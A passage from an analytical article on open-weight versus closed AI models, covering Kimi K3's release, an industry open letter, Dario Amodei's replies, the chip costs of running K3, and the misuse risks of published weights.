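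Most companies have a weaker version of this protection because they use open models through a host. If an American host had to cut off a British firm, the firm could move to a host in another country and keep the same model. A firm that relied on Fable 5 could not do this, because every seller needed Anthropic's permission. Krikorian advises developers to keep an open model ready even if they mainly pay for a closed one.

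### Kimi K3 and the July letter

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the model a score of 88.3 on a test of command-line work, against 88.0 for Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though it trailed both on a test of professional tasks. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. One option was to sanction Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation, or training a model on another model's answers.

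Technology companies objected before the weights were released. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, had 235 corporate signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

The letter claims that open weights create competition among cloud companies, chip makers and application developers as well as among model developers. It also argues that customers who can run a model themselves are less likely to be locked in to one supplier, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". The June shutdown supports that last argument well.

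The letter does not mention app stores or default settings, which several signatories control. It does ask the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, which implicitly concedes that published weights are not enough.

Many signatories had something to gain. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to whoever runs the models, and Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten make money by hosting them. Google and OpenAI keep their best models closed but signed over the following weekend. Google also rents out computers that customers can use to run open models.

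Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about hostile governments or criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", but did not accept that they help defenders more than attackers or that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

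Amodei proposed stopping sales of powerful chips to China, acting against large-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. The first two measures would slow the Chinese laboratories that publish the strongest open models, so they would also benefit Anthropic commercially. Anthropic earns its money from closed models and was preparing to go public after a valuation of $965 billion in May, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this had never been his goal.

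### The argument over computing power

The dispute resumed in August, when the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei suggest Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense".

Amodei replied on X that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and serving powerful models takes so much computing power, but said this was very different from predicting that only one or a few companies would survive. He argued that open models solve only part of the problem, since someone still needs computing power to train and run them. He wanted rules that left room for open weights, and said Anthropic tried to propose regulation that would slow the largest developers and favour smaller ones.

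David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast who had been President Trump's AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. He predicted that a regulator would leave models waiting for approval, and wrote that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". Kahn answered that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. In November 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had similarly written that people seeking regulatory capture were using dubious studies to get rid of open models.

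These critics also had commercial interests. Baker's firm, Atreides Management, signed the July letter and in 2025 co-led a $1.1 billion investment in Cerebras, which makes AI chips and hosts open models. Sacks founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, and the start-ups that such firms fund benefit from cheap models. LeCun was working for Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, and has since founded his own AI company.

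Their objections to regulation may be sound, but they don't rebut Amodei's point about computing power, because a small company free of every rule could still be unable to afford the chips.

### How many chips Kimi K3 needs

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. The published files take up 1.56 terabytes, partly because some parts of the model use more precise numbers.

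K3 uses only 104 billion parameters, less than 4 per cent of its total, to produce each token. But different tokens use different parameters, so the whole model has to stay in memory (AMD, 2026).

Nvidia's H100 chip has about 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3's weights fill about 20 chips. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and it divides evenly only across certain numbers of chips. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes a working installation on 32 H100s. Eight of AMD's newer MI355X chips, with 288 gigabytes each, are enough.

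Renting Hyperstack's 32 chips costs $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for 30 days. This is a discounted rate for capacity that the company can take back.

Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. At those prices, the law firm's 500-token summary of a 10,000-token contract would cost 3.75 cents, and the firm would have to summarise about 41,000 contracts a day before renting its own chips became cheaper. Counting K3's reasoning text would lower that number, but a small firm would still be far below it.

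| Who wants to run K3 | What it takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Nearly 100 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop | Out of reach |
| A firm | About $46,000 a month for one copy | Worth it for very heavy use or secret data |
| A hosting company | Many copies, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for each installation | Practical, because customers share the cost |
| A government | For 1,000 copies, 32,000 H100s and about $560 million a year | Affordable for a rich country that can get the chips |

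People can run smaller models instead. In October Meta published Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktops, according to *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026). But by Mozilla's count, the best open model that fitted on a single chip in September scored 23 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index.

A thousand copies of K3 would use less than a tenth of the 350,000 H100s that Meta alone planned to own by the end of 2024. Running them for a year at Hyperstack's rate would still cost most of Britain's £500 million fund.

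Amodei is therefore right that open weights leave a barrier, but the barrier to running a model is much lower than the barrier to training one. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, while running one copy of K3 costs roughly half a million dollars a year. Many companies in many countries can afford that, and anyone else can buy access from them. Opening the weights lets many more companies run models but leaves training with a few developers.

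Releasing a model's weights also leaves the chips with a few suppliers. A government that downloads K3 to protect itself from another American order would probably run it on chips designed in the United States, whose sale Washington can also restrict, as it did with Huawei. Chips that a country already owns would keep working, which is a reason for Britain to spend on hardware as well as models.

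### Who will keep publishing

The protection also depends on someone continuing to publish strong models. OpenAI and Google publish some models, but not their best. Meta had moved from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, but changed course again in October. It released Muse Wonder, a stronger closed model, and published the weights of Muse Spark Open three days later. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from either, and that Muse Spark Open, which is free, will be good enough for many customers who might have paid for Muse Wonder.

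Alderson reported in June that Alibaba was offering some models first, or only, through its own API. DeepSeek, by contrast, had adopted more permissive terms. These companies can all change their minds, since publishing weights is a business decision they make separately for each model.

If they all stopped releasing open models, everyone could keep using K3, but it would fall behind. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so Mozilla's estimated lag of just over four months means that they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If that doubling continued for a year without new open releases, the ratio would reach 1.74 × 2^(12/5.5), or about 8.

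The old models would still hold down the price of work they already do well, such as summarising contracts, but would do little to limit the price of programming work that takes a person several days. DeepSeek gave a small example of the risk in August, when it raised its list prices for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Other hosts could still sell its published models for less, but they could not do so with a future model that DeepSeek kept to itself.

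Alderson's worst case is a world with three big Western developers and perhaps one or two Chinese ones formed by state-led mergers. Governments could also stop open-weight releases, though Mozilla reported in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. Konwinski proposes a research commons in which universities, companies and governments would share enough computing power to work at the frontier. He concedes that it could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories.

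### Misuse that no one can recall

If a developer can't withdraw a model from a British company, it can't withdraw it from a criminal either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer also can't see how people use the model or trace misuse to its source. It also warns that anyone with the means can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and share the altered version, and that even harmless retraining can weaken the safeguards by accident. A fix for a flaw reaches only those who choose to install it.

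Anthropic could act differently in June because it ran Fable 5 itself. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and applied it for every user when the model returned. The same central control had let the government cut off every user.

The cost of chips reduces the danger of misuse for now. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and skill. Cheaper chips would help both small firms and criminals. The research group Concordia AI wrote their framework with Z.ai, which publishes its own models' weights and so had little reason to exaggerate the risks.

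Amodei worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. That is a good argument for testing models before release, since nobody can reverse a release. It is a weaker argument against releasing models that fail to help with such tasks, and Amodei himself calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

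### What K3 changed for customers

K3 offered near-frontier quality at a lower price than Fable 5, but other hosts did not immediately undercut Moonshot. Seven offered the model on OpenRouter when the weights came out, and most charged exactly Moonshot's price (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The licence may be one reason. A hosting business whose group has revenue above $20 million in any 12 months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, and that agreement could include a fee. Hosts may also have been short of suitable chips in the first days.

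In June the US government decided who could use the best models. It could not control access to models a few months behind them, because their weights had been published, but published weights did not change who chooses the assistant on a phone.

Open weights most helped customers who feared a sudden cut-off. A firm with its own copy of K3 can keep using it within the licence without anyone's permission, and a firm that relies on a host can look for another host. Both still depend on Moonshot or a competitor to publish the next model.
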